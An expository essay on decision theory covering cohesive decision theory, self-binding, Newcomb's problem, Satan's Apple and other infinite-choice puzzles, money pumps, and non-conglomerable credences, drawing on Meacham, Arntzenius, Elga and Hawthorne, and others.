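# Cohesive decision theory and binding oneself to earlier plans

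## Choices, plans and the ability to bind oneself

Cohesive decision theory is the rule that an agent who faces a series of choices should do what the best plan prescribes. A plan specifies what to do in each situation that may arise, and the best plan is the one that is best according to, roughly, the beliefs and values the agent started out with, or ought to have started out with. Meacham (2010) proposed the rule in *Binding and Its Consequences*, during a dispute over agents who foresee a loss but incur it anyway because they cannot bind themselves. To bind oneself is to commit irrevocably, now, to a future course of action.

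Most people have at some point wanted to bind themselves to a plan. Johanna Thoma's *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) describes a woman who, at the start of a coffee break, would like to stream one episode of a show and then get back to work. After the first episode she will prefer to watch another, and after the second she will wish, as she did at the start, that she had stopped at one. At the start, she ranks watching nothing between watching one episode and watching two, since the break would be boring but the work would get done. If we add to Thoma's example a program that costs a dollar and cuts off the stream after one episode, she would do well to buy it, even though she could get the same outcome for free by switching off the stream herself.

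Suppose binding herself to a plan would have been best, but nothing binds her. By the preferences she has before and after the break, she should still follow the plan. But during the break, following it means acting on a preference she no longer has, and Thoma takes seriously the complaint that this would put a person under the "dead hand of the past".

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) argue in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* that the ability to bind oneself can be indispensable even to someone whose values never change and who is perfectly rational at every moment. If they are right, someone who didn't waver as she does might still need the program.

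### Credence, utility and expected utility

Decision theorists use two sets of numbers to describe an agent. Her credences are her degrees of belief, represented as probabilities, so if her credence in rain is 0.8, her credence in no rain is 0.2. Her utilities measure how much she values each possible outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is given the act.

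The standard Bayesian rule for updating credences on new evidence is conditionalization. When the agent becomes certain of some proposition E, her new credence in any hypothesis H should equal her old credence in H given E, which is her old credence in H and E together divided by her old credence in E. For example, when a fair die is rolled, her credence in a six is 1/6 and her credence in an even number is 1/2. If she learns that the number is even, her credence in a six becomes 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. This update neither depends on her utilities nor changes them, so she may later rank the same acts differently merely because she knows more.

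Meacham writes the expected utility of an act a as

EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) × u(w)

where the sum runs over all possible worlds w, a world being a complete way things might turn out. The term u(w) is the agent's utility for the world, and cr(w : a) is her credence in that world on the supposition that she performs a. Standard decision theory requires her to perform an act whose expected utility is at least as large as that of any alternative.

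The colon is a placeholder, and decision theorists disagree about how to interpret it. Evidential decision theorists use the ordinary conditional credence, as conditionalization does. This is how likely the agent would consider the world to be if she learned that she had performed the act. Causal decision theorists use how likely the act would be to bring the world about, and ignore anything the act merely indicates.

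The weights should depend on the act because an act can affect which state of the world comes about. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student who would rather not study for an exam. Given that she will pass, or given that she will fail, the only difference studying makes is that she has less fun. Not studying therefore dominates studying, which means that it is better in every possible state of the world. But it would be silly to conclude that she shouldn't study, because studying affects whether she passes.

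In Schwarz's example, the student is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. She values passing without fun at 1, failing without fun at −8, passing with fun at 5 and failing with fun at −2. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. Dominance reasoning is reliable only when the states do not depend on the act, and evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about which kind of dependence matters.

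### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the case that divides them in 1969 and named it after William Newcomb, the physicist who thought of it. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which an agent stands before a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and she left before the agent chose.

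| | Prediction: one box | Prediction: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose each dollar adds one unit of utility. For an evidential decision theorist, the million is 99% likely to be there if she takes one box, so the expected utility of taking one box is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. If she takes both, the opaque box is 99% likely to be empty, so the expected utility is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. She therefore takes one box, and with these prizes she would do the same for any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate.

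The causal decision theorist compares the options within each column. The money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the prediction was. The student was wrong to use an argument of this form because studying influences the exam result. Here the agent cannot influence a prediction that has already been made, so the causal decision theorist accepts the dominance argument and takes both boxes.

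Suppose the agent is undecided, with credence 0.5 in each choice. Her credence is 0.495 that she will take one box and the opaque box is full, 0.005 that she will take one box and the opaque box is empty, 0.005 that she will take both and the opaque box is full, and 0.495 that she will take both and the opaque box is empty. To assess taking both boxes evidentially, she discards the worlds where she takes one box and scales up the rest to sum to 1, which gives a probability of 0.01 that the opaque box is full.

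To assess the same act causally, she can use imaging, which moves the credence of each one-box world to the nearest world in which she takes both boxes. The nearest world has to have the same contents in the opaque box, since her choice cannot alter them. The 0.495 from "one box, full" therefore moves to "both boxes, full", and the probability that the opaque box is full is 0.5. Taking both is then worth 501,000 and taking one is worth 500,000. A different starting credence would shift both totals, but the gap would stay at 1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes several other ways to fill the slot causally, and in Newcomb's problem they all favor taking both boxes.

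Philosophers have argued about the case for more than fifty years without settling it. Schwarz argues for taking both boxes by imagining a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would be better for you. She will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, so you may as well take both without waiting for the signal.

One-boxers argue that nearly everyone who took one box left with a million, while nearly everyone who took both left with a thousand. The usual reply is that people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but nobody gets rich by flying business class. That reply is fair about airlines but less obviously fair about Newcomb's predictor, who awards the million based only on what she expects the agent to choose. Yudkowsky and Soares insist that an agent need only predictably take one box to collect the million.

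### Decision trees and foresight

Newcomb's problem contains a single choice. Decision theorists represent a series of choices as a tree. The agent starts at the root and picks a branch at each choice point. Some branches lead to further choice points, often after she has learned something new, and every path ends in an outcome.

The coffee break has two choice points. At the first, the woman can skip the show or watch an episode. If she watches one, she can then stop or watch a second. In this example, her utilities at the start of the break are invented numbers, with 10 for one episode, 6 for none and 0 for two.

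A naive chooser treats every path through the tree as open to her and ignores what she will later do. She aims for the 10, watches the first episode, wants another, and ends up with 0. A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices and works backward from them. She sees that she would keep watching at the second choice point, so she rules out the path to 10, compares 6 with 0, and skips the show. She avoids the worst outcome but misses the best one, and she would gain by buying the cut-off program at any price worth less than 4 on her scale.

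Ulysses, who orders his crew to tie him to the mast so that he can sail past the Sirens, is the textbook sophisticated chooser. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, find it hard to deny that he chooses wisely, given his preferences. They also report the complaint that his present self has to play against his future self, and that he does worse over the whole voyage than if he had sailed past untied and gone home without the humiliation. Steele and Stefánsson nevertheless treat sophisticated choice as the rational approach. They doubt that it makes sense to choose against one's present preferences for the sake of an earlier plan, as Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice can require.

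Philosophers dispute whether a bad series of choices counts against the individual choices in it. Brian Skyrms considered sophisticated agents who maximize expected utility but plan to revise their credences by some rule other than conditionalization. He proved that in certain contrived decision trees, such an agent will choose a series that is sure to leave her worse off, by her own lights, than another she could have had with a different learning rule. Steele and Stefánsson's entry presents this as a way of testing rules for belief change. But it is not obvious why a sure loss over a series could discredit a way of learning but never a way of choosing.

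One answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a common view, is based on what an agent can control. She can adopt the option in front of her at will, but she cannot carry out a whole series of choices at will, because she has to make each one when its time comes. On this view, a series is rational if every choice in it is rational, and the series needs no separate assessment.

Sometimes good parts do guarantee a good whole. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine someone choosing a party outfit from finitely many shoes, socks and pants. Her green pants go better than any of her other pants with every combination of shoes and socks, so she should wear them. The proof depends on there being a best outfit, and there must be at least one because the number of outfits is finite. Any best outfit must include the green pants, because swapping them into an outfit without them would improve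 it.

In the coffee break example, good parts don't add up to a good whole because the woman's preferences change. Newcomb's problem can produce the same failure in someone whose preferences don't change. Suppose that, before the predictor makes a prediction, someone offers a causal decision theorist a device that will bind her to take one box. She "would leap at" the offer, as Yudkowsky and Soares put it, because being bound at that stage still influences the prediction. If the 99% accuracy holds either way, she expects $990,000 with the device and $11,000 without it, since she foresees that she would otherwise take both boxes. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 for the device.

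Her utilities are the same before and after the prediction, and she learns nothing in between about what is in the opaque box. The only relevant change is in what her choice can still influence. If nobody offers her the device, she will take both boxes, and according to causal decision theory she will be right to. Whether she should take one box anyway, because that was the plan worth binding herself to, is the same question the coffee drinker faces, except that her utilities stay fixed.

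In *Bayesianism, infinite decisions, and binding* (draft October 2003; *Mind*, 2004), Arntzenius and colleagues argue that rational people who cannot bind themselves may lose out in such cases, and that the fault lies in that inability and not in their rationality. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (draft May 20, 2009; *Philosophical Studies*, 2010), Meacham replies that a decision rule can keep people out of these losses without any binding, and he defines cohesive expected utility as part of that argument. Also in 2009, Wei Dai posted updateless decision theory online. The name now covers a family of rules under which an agent chooses a whole policy using a prior that she does not revise in light of what she observes, and then acts on that policy. Yudkowsky and Soares later listed Dai and Meacham among those who had explored ideas reminiscent of their own functional decision theory.

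## Diagnosing an infinite series of choices that ends in disaster

Arntzenius and colleagues reached their view of binding through puzzles in which someone receives infinitely many offers, finds each one attractive, and is certain to lose by accepting them all. They diagnose such cases by specifying details that the puzzles usually omit. They ask whether the person chooses everything at once or one offer at a time. If she chooses one at a time, they ask whether she can bind herself to a plan and, if she can't, whether she thinks her present choice will influence her later ones. The answers can change what she ought to do even if the offers and her values stay the same.

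### Forgetting about later offers

Two of the puzzles involve a fairly simple mistake. In "Rouble Trouble", Donald pays the Bank of Russia a million dollars for infinitely many offers of free money. At 12:00 the bank offers him ten roubles, numbered 1 to 10, on condition that he burn number 1. At 12:30 it offers him the next ten, on condition that he burn the lowest-numbered rouble he then has, which is number 2. The third offer comes at 12:45, and the gaps keep halving, so all the offers are made before 1:00.

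Each offer Donald accepts leaves him nine roubles richer, so after n offers he holds 9n roubles. He accepts them all, but at 1:00 he has nothing because he has already burned every rouble. He burned rouble 1 at the first offer, rouble 2 at the second, and so on.

In "Trumped", Donald is in Purgatory, where he will stay forever unless he makes a deal. God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. A day in Heaven is as good as a day in Hell is bad, so he accepts. The next evening God offers two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell, and he accepts again. This happens every evening, so he spends eternity in Hell.

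In both stories Donald judges each offer as though no others were coming. If he will accept infinitely many of the bank's later offers, he will end up with nothing but ash whether or not he accepts the first, so the first is not worth nine roubles to him. Arntzenius and colleagues don't say which of God's offers he should accept. That depends on facts missing from the story, such as whether God would come back after a refusal.

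### Satan's Apple

Someone who thinks about later offers can still end up with a disastrous outcome. In *A principle about infinite sequences of decisions*, Pruss (2022) calls Satan's Apple perhaps the most vivid of the many paradoxes of this type. In Meacham's version, Satan cuts an apple in half, cuts the remaining half in half, and so on forever. He will offer Eve the first piece in a minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, making all the offers within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the first is worth 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she has to leave the Garden of Eden, a loss of 10 for her. Eve knows all of this.

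The whole apple is worth 1, so taking every piece leaves her with 1 − 10 = −9. Refusing every piece leaves her with 0, and taking just the first ten leaves her with 1023/1024.

Satan advises her to think about one piece at a time, starting with piece 1. Let x be the total value of the other pieces she takes.

| | She takes finitely many other pieces | She takes infinitely many other pieces |
|---|---|---|
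| Take piece 1 | x + 1/2 | x + 1/2 − 10 |
| Refuse piece 1 | x | x − 10 |

Taking piece 1 adds 1/2 in both columns. In the first column, one more piece still leaves her with a finite number. In the second, she loses the Garden whether or not she takes piece 1. Taking piece 1 therefore dominates refusing it. By the same reasoning, she should take piece 2, which adds 1/4, and every piece after that.

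### Choosing every piece at once

Suppose that Eve has to choose all at once, say by handing Satan a list of the pieces she wants. Satan argues that piece 1 must be on the list because taking it dominates refusing it, and that the same goes for every other piece. But then she would have to hand in the complete list, which is worth −9, even though a blank list is worth 0. Taking piece 1 does dominate refusing it, but Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that it doesn't follow that Eve must choose a list with piece 1 on it.

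The same inference was valid for the party outfit with the green pants, because one of finitely many outfits has to be best. Eve, however, has no best list, because adding a piece improves any finite list and any infinite list is worth at most −9. Whichever list she hands in, another would have been better, so that can't be a decisive objection to it.

She still has to hand something in. Arntzenius and colleagues suggest that she take some very large finite number of pieces, which gets her very close to 1. Meacham makes this advice more precise with a rule for cases without a best act. When the available expected utilities have a least upper bound, an agent may perform any act whose expected utility is within some tiny fixed distance of that bound. If the distance is a millionth of a unit, Eve may stop after 20 pieces, because the rest of the apple is then worth 1/2^20, slightly less than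 a millionth.

### Choosing one piece at a time

If Eve can bind herself, choosing one piece at a time is hardly different from choosing all her pieces at once. Before the first offer, she can commit to taking the first million pieces and no more, and then she has no decisions left to make. Many such plans are good, though there is still no best one.

Suppose she plans to stop after a million pieces but can't bind herself to that plan. When Satan offers her the next piece, she is free to change her mind. She has already taken a million pieces, and one more can't make the total infinite. If she thinks that taking it won't make her take more later, she has a reason to take it and none to refuse, even though she planned to stop.

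Her best choice then depends on how she thinks her choices are connected. Suppose she is confident that taking piece 1 would cause her to take all the others and that refusing it would cause her to refuse them all. Then taking piece 1 is worth −9 and refusing it is worth 0, so she should refuse. Satan's table is misleading in this case because her choice affects which column she is in. Dominance reasoning misled the student who didn't want to study for the same reason.

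The connection would have to be extremely strong. Jamie Dreier pointed out to Arntzenius and colleagues that even a tiny fixed chance of lapsing would defeat it. Suppose that after refusing piece 1, Eve has a one in ten million chance of accepting each later piece, independently of the others. Because there are infinitely many pieces, the probability that she accepts infinitely many of them is 1. A commitment that fails this rarely would be good enough for almost any ordinary purpose, but it would not protect Eve. Her chance of lapsing would have to shrink from piece to piece. If it halved each time, for instance, she would almost surely lapse only finitely often.

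In the last case, Eve is certain throughout that her present choice has no influence on her later ones. She may then treat the later choices as fixed, which makes the table reliable, so she should take piece 1 and, by the same reasoning, every other piece. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that Eve is rationally required to get herself thrown out of the Garden. With Meacham's numbers, she foreseeably ends up nine units worse off than if she had refused every piece.

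"Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding" tries to make this easier to accept by replacing Eve with an infinite line of advisors. Each sits in a separate cubicle, decides about one piece, and cares only about Eve. Suppose every advisor except #37 has already decided. If the others have accepted infinitely many pieces, #37 can't keep Eve in the Garden, and if they haven't, #37 can't get her expelled. So #37 should accept the piece, since Eve is better off with it. The others should accept theirs for the same reason, and Eve is expelled although every advisor did the best that one advisor could.

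It is hard to blame advisor #37. But the advisors are different people, whereas Eve makes all of her choices herself and remembers the earlier ones. Philosophers disagree about whether this difference matters. Defenders of time-slice rationality think it does not. They hold that what is rational for a person at a time depends only on her mental states at that time.

An evidential decision theorist might also advise #37 differently. If the advisors are similar, #37 would gain evidence by refusing the piece that the others are refusing theirs, and that evidence could be worth far more than a sliver of apple. Arntzenius and colleagues are causal decision theorists, so they don't count this as a reason to refuse. Meacham avoids the disagreement by stipulating that Eve considers her choices causally or evidentially independent, whichever matters to her theory. On both theories, she should then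 take every piece.

### Good bets that add up to a certain loss

Eve's case involves no chance, but the same pattern can arise with bets. In "Trouble in St. Petersburg", a stranger, Ivan, will toss a fair coin until it lands tails. He offers Bill, who values dollars linearly, an endless list of bets. In the first, Bill loses $1 if the coin never lands tails and wins $3 if it lands tails on the first toss. In each later bet, the possible loss is twice the previous loss plus $2, and the possible win is twice the previous win plus $3. If neither condition of a bet is met, no money changes hands.

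| Bet | Bill loses | Bill wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if tails never comes (chance 0) | $3 if tails first comes on toss 1 (chance 1/2) | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if tails first comes on toss 1 (chance 1/2) | $9 if tails first comes on toss 2 (chance 1/4) | −$2 + $2.25 = $0.25 |
| 3 | $10 if tails first comes on toss 2 (chance 1/4) | $21 if tails first comes on toss 3 (chance 1/8) | −$2.50 + $2.625 = $0.125 |
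| 4 | $22 if tails first comes on toss 3 (chance 1/8) | $45 if tails first comes on toss 4 (chance 1/16) | −$2.75 + $2.8125 = $0.0625 |

Every bet has a positive expected gain, so Bill takes them all. If the first tails comes on toss 1, he wins $3 on bet 1 and loses $4 on bet 2. If it comes on toss 2, he wins $9 on bet 2 and loses $10 on bet 3. If it comes on toss 3, he wins $21 on bet 3 and loses $22 on bet 4. He has a net loss of $1 whichever toss it comes on, and if tails never comes, he loses $1 on bet 1. Since Bill loses $1 in every case, Ivan doesn't need to toss the coin before asking for the money.

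After the first bet, the expected gains halve each time, so together they add up to $2, but the expected gain from the whole package is −$1. To see where the $2 comes from, suppose Bill stops after four bets. He has a 7/8 chance of losing $1, which happens if tails comes up within the first three tosses. He has a 1/16 chance of winning $45 on bet 4 and keeping it, because he hasn't taken the bet that would have canceled it. Otherwise he breaks even. His expected gain is therefore about $1.94, and it comes entirely from the last bet. If he takes every bet, there is no last bet, so each possible win comes with a larger loss.

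When Bill has to choose all at once, the diagnosis is the same as for Eve. He isn't required to take bet 1 merely because adding it to any selection of other bets never lowers his expected gain. Taking any finite number of bets is better than taking none, taking none is better than taking all, and no selection is best. Some selections can't be ranked by expected gain. If he takes only the odd-numbered bets, the terms of the sum that should give his expected gain keep growing and changing sign, so the sum doesn't converge.

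The usual way to rule out such cases is to require that rational people have bounded utilities, meaning there is a limit on how good things can get for them. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that this misses the source of the trouble. Ivan could split each bet into many small ones and offer each to a different person, who would risk $1 for a chance of winning more than $2. Each bet would be favorable to the person taking it, even with bounded utilities, and Ivan would still be sure to make his dollar. They also describe a version without chance, in which infinitely many friends stand in a line, numbered from 0. Friend 1 gives $1 to friend 0, friend 2 gives $2 to friend 1, and so on, and everyone ends up a dollar richer.

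### Whether the series itself can be irrational

Arntzenius and colleagues draw two theses from these cases. The first is that in infinite cases, a person who makes all her choices at once is not rationally required to choose her dominant options. The second is that a person who decides on one offer at a time may be unable to coordinate her choices well enough to avoid disaster if she can't bind herself and believes that her present choices don't influence her later ones. They attribute this to her inability to bind herself, not to irrationality. Meacham generalizes this excuse into what he calls the Binding Principle, which excuses the decision rule she follows as well as the person.

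Arntzenius and colleagues reject one reply to the second thesis, which is that each of Eve's choices is rational but the series isn't, because rationality also includes norms for whole series of choices that don't reduce to norms for the choices in them. They argue that such norms would have no motivational force, because a person only ever faces particular decisions at particular times.

They test this position on Fred, who has to say "0" or "1" on each of infinitely many occasions. He wins a big prize if and only if he says "1" infinitely often. He can't bind himself, and he is certain that what he says on one occasion won't influence what he says later. On each occasion he reasons that one more "1" can't affect whether he wins, so he doesn't care which he says. He says "0" every time and wins nothing.

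Fred looks more foolish than Eve, since all he had to do was keep saying "1", and he had no reason not to. Arntzenius and colleagues reply that the case is underdescribed. Before the first occasion, Fred may have been able to form an intention to say "1" every time. They assume that such an intention would have made him more likely to win, even though it wouldn't have bound him. If he could have formed it and didn't, he was irrational at that point. If he couldn't, or if he did and was unlucky, he made no irrational decision.

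This is a good answer for Fred. Once he intends to say "1", he has no reason to change his mind, whereas Eve has a reason to abandon her plan as soon as she reaches the next piece. Fred's intention can also be far less reliable than Eve's must be. If it gives him an independent chance of just one in ten million of saying "1" on each occasion, he is virtually certain to win, by Dreier's reasoning.

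The answer does less to settle the general dispute. In the version where Fred can't form the intention, someone who believes in global norms will still say that playing an endless string of zeros was irrational. Arntzenius and colleagues can only repeat that none of his decisions was irrational.

### The comparison with money pumps

Other philosophers have answered by comparing Eve with the victim of a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the trader worse off although she favored each trade when she made it. The standard victim has cyclical preferences. Say she prefers coffee to tea, cocoa to coffee, and tea to cocoa, and would pay at least a cent for each swap. She starts with tea, pays a cent to trade it for coffee, another for cocoa, and another to get her tea back. Many decision theorists take her loss to show that cyclical preferences are irrational.

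Eve's preferences have something like a cycle in the limit, though they contain no actual cycle. She prefers taking one piece to taking none, two to one, and so on without end, but she ranks taking every piece below taking none. Once outside the Garden, she would pay up to 9 units to have everything undone, and Satan could then start cutting another apple. Yet it seems perfectly sensible to want first of all to stay in the Garden, and after that to want more apple. If Eve is rational even though Satan can exploit her like this, then being exploitable doesn't show that a person is irrational, and the money pump argument against cyclical preferences fails.

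Arntzenius and colleagues already accept a similar conclusion about Dutch books, which are packages of bets that someone finds individually favorable but that together guarantee a loss. They think the best argument that such a person is irrational assumes that judging each bet favorable commits her to judging the whole package favorable. Eve's apple is a counterexample to the corresponding principle about deals without chance, so they see no reason to believe the principle about bets when the package is infinite. They conclude that infinite Dutch books show nothing about rationality, and they leave open how much finite ones show. They could say the same about money pumps and keep the argument against the tea drinker, because she makes only three trades.

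But Russell and Isaacs (2020) point out in *Infinite Prospects* that Arntzenius and colleagues give two arguments, and only the first depends on infinity. The first is that a person can hardly be at fault for choosing a dominated option when every option is dominated, which requires infinitely many options. The second is that a series of choices contains no failure of rationality if none of the choices in it does. If this second argument excuses an Eve who cannot bind herself, it also undermines arguments that fault people for losses over two or three steps. The tea drinker, too, can say that she favored every trade when she made it and had no way to bind herself.

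So the comparison does make the diagnosis harder to accept. Anyone who excuses Eve because each of her choices was rational can't call the tea drinker irrational just because she ends up with a loss. They would have to object to her preferences directly, for instance by arguing that no assignment of utilities to the three drinks could match them. That objection doesn't apply to Eve, since Meacham's numbers represent her preferences.

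The comparison doesn't show that Eve reasons badly at any point, though, and foresight gives Arntzenius and colleagues some support. Suppose the trading ends as soon as the tea drinker refuses an offer. If she thinks ahead while holding coffee, she will realize that after accepting cocoa she would pay to swap it for tea. She would then end up with tea, having paid two more cents. She prefers coffee to tea, so she refuses the cocoa, and the money pump stops after one trade. Her preferences are still cyclical, but she avoids the loss.

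Foresight can't rescue Eve in the same way. In the original story she knows what is coming and takes every piece anyway. Suppose instead that, as in the tea drinker's case, Satan leaves at the first refusal, and Eve loses the Garden only if she takes every piece. She should then take the present piece if she expects to refuse a later one, and refuse it if she expects to take all the later ones. But no forecast of her own choices is consistent with this rule. If there were a point after which she would take every piece, the rule would require her to refuse the next one. So after any given piece there would have to be another that she would refuse. But then the rule would require her to take every piece, including the ones she was forecast to refuse.

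The tea drinker can therefore avoid the loss even though her preferences are defective, while Eve, whose preferences have no such defect, can't avoid it through foresight. This is some evidence that the loss comes from being unable to coordinate one's choices, as Arntzenius and colleagues maintain. But Eve's decision rule could still be at fault, since a different rule might have let her stop. Two choices can also be enough to produce a foreseeable loss, so the problem doesn't require infinitely many offers.

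## Diagnosing two-step losses when new information arrives

A person can make a foreseeable loss in just two choices if what they learn before each one changes which option looks better. Arntzenius and colleagues build such a case from the puzzle "Two Tickets to Paradise". Bill, who still values dollars linearly, owns lottery ticket A, which will turn out to be worth $1, $2, $4 or some higher power of 2. For one cent, the lottery officials will swap it for ticket B. If A is worth $1, B will be worth $2. Otherwise B has a 3/7 chance of being worth twice as much as A and a 4/7 chance of being worth half as much.

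If A is worth $4, the expected value of B is 3/7 × 8 + 4/7 × 2 = 32/7, or about $4.57. For any higher value of A, the expected value of B is also 8/7 of A's value. Bill concludes that he should swap no matter what A is worth, and he pays the cent. The officials then offer him, for another cent, a "very special ticket" whose value depends on B's exactly as B's depends on A's. He pays again, and they give him back ticket A.

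The officials haven't lied, because the tickets are symmetrical. The chance that A is worth 2^n dollars and B is worth 2^(n+1) is 1/8 × (3/4)^n, for n = 0, 1, 2, …, and the chance that the values are the other way round is the same. Someone who knows the value of either ticket should therefore expect the other to be worth more. But Bill knows neither value, so we might suspect that he went wrong by reasoning as if he did.

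### The two-round game

In the next version the player does learn the values. The officials have already run the lottery in secret. In round 1 they tell her what A is worth. She can stick, or she can pay one cent to have the value of B minus the value of A added to her bank account. The officials then erase her memory of A's value, but not of her choice. In round 2 they tell her what B is worth, and she can stick or pay one cent to receive the value of A minus the value of B.

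Suppose A is worth $4. Paying has an expected gain of about $0.56 after the fee, so she pays, planning to stick in round 2. She then forgets A's value and learns that B is worth $8. Now she expects A to be worth about $9.14 (64/7), so paying again has an expected gain of about $1.13. She remembers her plan and knows that two payments will leave her two cents down, but she can't take back the first payment, and sticking now looks worse than paying. She would reason the same way whatever the tickets were worth, so she can foresee the loss before the game starts.

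| Plan | Expected gain before the game | Expected gain if she knows only that A is worth $4 | Expected gain if she knows only that B is worth $8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stick, then stick | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pay, then pay | −$0.02 | −$0.02 | −$0.02 |
| Pay, then stick | undefined | $0.56 | −$1.15 |
| Stick, then pay | undefined | −$0.58 | $1.13 |

Arntzenius and colleagues find no fault with her reasoning in either round. They blame the loss on her inability to control her later self and say that a player who can bind herself "can and should commit to sticking in both rounds".

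### Choosing a plan before the game

That advice is harder to justify than it looks, because two of the plans have no expected value before the game. If she pays and then sticks, she gains B − A, less a cent. There is a 1/8 × (3/4)^n chance that B exceeds A by 2^n dollars, which contributes 1/8 × (3/2)^n to her expected gain. These contributions (1/8, 3/16, 9/32 and so on) keep growing, so their sum is infinite. The cases in which A exceeds B contribute an infinite expected loss in the same way, and infinity minus infinity is undefined.

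Before the game, then, she can tell that sticking twice beats paying twice, but she can't use expected value to work out whether it beats paying once. She could sensibly appeal to symmetry rather than expected utility, since she has no reason yet to prefer B to A and a swap costs a cent.

A bigger problem is that she can do better than sticking twice if her plan may depend on what the officials tell her. Suppose she binds herself to pay, in either round, only if the ticket she hears about is worth $4 or less. She can follow this plan without remembering round 1. If both tickets are worth $4 or less, she pays twice and loses two cents. If both are worth more, she never pays. If one is worth $4 and the other $8, she pays only on hearing about the $4 ticket and gains $3.99. The chance of this is 9/64, so her expected gain is about $0.55.

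A cutoff of $8 raises the expected gain to about $0.83, and each further doubling of the cutoff raises it again, without limit. But if she drops the cutoff altogether, she pays in both rounds and is sure to lose two cents. She therefore has no best plan, as in the case of Eve and her apple.

The advice to stick twice is therefore wrong for a player who maximizes expected utility and can bind herself to any plan, and it is unclear what should replace it. Meacham's rule for cases without a best act or an upper bound permits any act whose expected utility exceeds some large threshold. If the threshold is a million, she needs a cutoff of 2^38 dollars, about $275 billion. She would then have roughly one chance in 220,000 of winning that amount, and would otherwise win nothing or lose two cents.

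Arntzenius and colleagues are still right that binding herself to her plan would help her, and it would help more than they suggest. Without binding, a player with a $4 cutoff would abandon her plan as soon as she heard about an $8 ticket.

### Losing without forgetting

The player's loss also depends on her amnesia. If she remembered in round 2 that A was worth $4, she would know that swapping back would cost her $4, and she would not swap. Meacham points out that we shouldn't expect a decision rule to recommend itself to someone who knows she will forget something relevant, since she will later choose with faulty credences. One could therefore blame the loss on the forgetting rather than on her decision rule or her inability to bind herself.

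Russell and Isaacs describe a similar loss without any forgetting. Lin owns a ticket for a St. Petersburg gamble, which pays $2 if a coin first lands heads on the first flip, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. She values the ticket at more than any finite amount of money. A stranger offers her $100 plus a ticket for an identical gamble on another coin in exchange for hers. Lin spends $50 travelling to make the swap, but when she arrives she learns that the stranger's ticket will pay $16, so she keeps her own and goes home. She would have done the same whatever finite payout she had learned of, so she was bound to waste the $50.

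Lin could avoid this loss by predicting her change of mind and staying home, but in a variant of the case, predicting it leads her to lose money. The stranger is coming to her and will tell her what her ticket pays, then offer a swap that requires her to add $100. She knows that she would accept, whatever the figure. She now considers that worse than losing $50, so she pays $50 to avoid the meeting. She could have met the stranger, declined the swap and kept her ticket without paying anything.

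Russell and Isaacs blame Lin's preferences. They propose the Countable Sure Thing Principle, which applies when exactly one of a finite or endless list of possibilities must be true and each has a positive probability. If a person would prefer one option to another given each possibility, she should prefer it before she knows which is true. Lin prefers her own ticket given any payoff of the stranger's ticket, and she prefers the stranger's ticket given any payoff of her own. She can't satisfy the principle, because it would require her to prefer each ticket to the other before she learns either payoff.

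### Gretel's bets

Lin and the ticket player both care about unlimited amounts of money. Gretel gets into the same kind of trouble with stakes of $3. Someone has thrown a dart at a square board, and her credence that it landed in a certain region R is 1/3. The board is partitioned, meaning it is divided into cells that don't overlap and together cover it, and she will soon learn which cell the dart landed in. Whichever cell it is, her credence in R will rise to 2/3.

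This could happen if R is a vertical strip. The strip contains as many vertical lines as there are points outside it, so we can pair each line with one outside point and treat each pair as a cell. If Gretel learns that the dart hit either a particular line or the point paired with it, it would be odd for her to be almost certain that it hit the point. Arntzenius and colleagues prove that if her credence in the point, given that the dart hit the point or its line, is always below 0.999, then her credence in some strip must rise in this way. The figures 1/3 and 2/3 just keep the arithmetic simple.

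Before she learns the cell, Gretel can take a bet that costs her $3 if the dart is in R and pays her $2 otherwise. Its expected gain is 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 3 = 1/3 of a dollar. After she learns the cell, she can take a bet that pays $2 if the dart is in R and costs $3 otherwise, which by then is also worth 1/3 of a dollar to her. If she takes both, she loses $1 wherever the dart landed. She can foresee all of this, and if she could bind herself, she would commit to declining the second bet. Unlike the ticket player, she can rank her plans in advance. Taking only the first bet is worth 1/3 of a dollar, taking neither is worth nothing, and taking both is worth −$1.

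Gretel's credences are non-conglomerable. This means that for some proposition, partition and number x, her credence in the proposition is below x, but her credence in it given each cell of the partition is above x. This can't happen when the partition has finitely many cells, each with positive probability. For example, someone who is confident of sun given that tomorrow is cold, and confident of sun given that it isn't, has to be confident of sun, because her overall credence is a weighted average of the other two. DiBella's *The qualitative paradox of non-conglomerability* uses "paradox" to mean the claim that a rational person's credences could be non-conglomerable.

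The archangel Gabriel has the same problem for a different reason. God will pick one of infinitely many planets, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Gabriel considers them all equally likely. His credence in each is infinitesimal, or smaller than any positive real number. These credences violate countable additivity, which requires that, for any infinite numbered list of incompatible propositions, the probability that one of them is true equals the sum of their probabilities.

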